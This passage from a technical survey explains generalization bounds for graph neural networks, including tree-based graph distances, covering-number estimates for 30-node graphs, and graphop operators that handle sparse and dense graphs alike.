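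For a path of four nodes and a star with three leaves, where every node has the same feature, the distance at one level compares only the degrees divided by 4. These values are 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 for the path, and 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 for the star. The best matching leaves two differences of 1/4, so the distance, which is the average over the four nodes, is 1/8. For the ring and the triangles, all the computation trees match, so the distance is zero at every level.

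Rauchwerger and colleagues prove that the networks are Lipschitz in this distance and can separate graphs that are far apart in it. They also show that, for any radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space, which gives generalization bounds for every data distribution. Earlier distances lacked at least one of these properties or applied only to graphs without features. A finite cover can still be very large, so this result alone does not make the bounds usable.

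In *Covered Forest*, Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) extend the theory of graph similarity to study how graph structure, the aggregation function and the loss affect generalization. They criticise earlier analyses for often overlooking graph structure, covering only particular aggregation functions, and using the 0–1 loss, which is hard to optimise.

Restricting the size of the graphs makes the cover much smaller. According to the survey by Vasileiou and colleagues, about $m_n/(k+1)$ balls of radius $8k/n^2$ cover the graphs with $n$ nodes, where $m_n$ is the number of these graphs that 1-WL can separate. For $n = 30$ and $k = 10$, this gives about $m_n/11$ balls of radius about 0.09.

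There are about $3\times10^{98}$ different graphs with 30 nodes and no features, so the cover needs at most about $3\times10^{97}$ balls. Levie's formula gives about $10^{19{,}700}$ balls at the much coarser radius of one half. The bound requires more training graphs than balls, so even the smaller cover is useless for a general distribution over such graphs. But only balls that contain graphs from the data distribution count, so the bound can be much better if the data consist of a few kinds of similar graphs.

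### Sparse graphs of unlimited size

The graphon approach fails for sparse graphs because nearly all of the unit square is empty. The edges of a ring of a million nodes fill only two millionths of the square, so its graphon is almost the same as that of a graph with no edges. A network that divides its sums by $n$ also barely distinguishes the two graphs. The table shows what each node receives if all nodes have the feature 1.

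| Aggregation | Ring, 10 nodes | Ring, 1,000,000 nodes | Complete graph, 10 nodes | Complete graph, 1,000,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 9 | 999,999 |
| Sum divided by $n$ | 0.2 | 0.000002 | 0.9 | 0.999999 |
| Sum weighted by $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Amran and colleagues point out that, with sums divided by $n$, a network gives roughly the same output for all large sparse graphs. Plain sums work on sparse graphs but go to infinity on dense ones. Earlier theories could therefore cover only dense graphs of any size or sparse graphs of limited size. The aggregation in the last row can suit both kinds of graph. There, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees of the two nodes on an edge.

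Their alternative, the graphop, represents a graph by its effect on node features. It is a symmetric linear operator that takes one value per node, returns one aggregated value per node, and never turns non-negative values into negative ones. For a very large ring, it adds the values at each node's two neighbors. It remains well defined in the limit, even though the edges no longer fill any area of the square.

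Amran and colleagues restrict the analysis to bounded fiber operators, which cannot increase the largest value of their input by more than a constant factor. These operators include sparse and dense graphs of every size, and their limits. Finitely many balls cover the space, both in a distance between operators and in a distance based on computation trees. The networks are Lipschitz in the operator distance. In the tree distance, they have the weaker property that sufficiently close graphs give similar outputs, with the same threshold for closeness across all the networks. This is still enough for the covering argument, so the generalization gap goes to zero as the number of training graphs grows.

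For a finite graph, the smallest constant for the operator is the largest row sum of the operator's matrix. If sums are divided by $n$, this constant is at most 1 on any graph. With plain sums, the constant is the maximum degree, so graphs may have any number of nodes, but their degrees must stay within a fixed limit.
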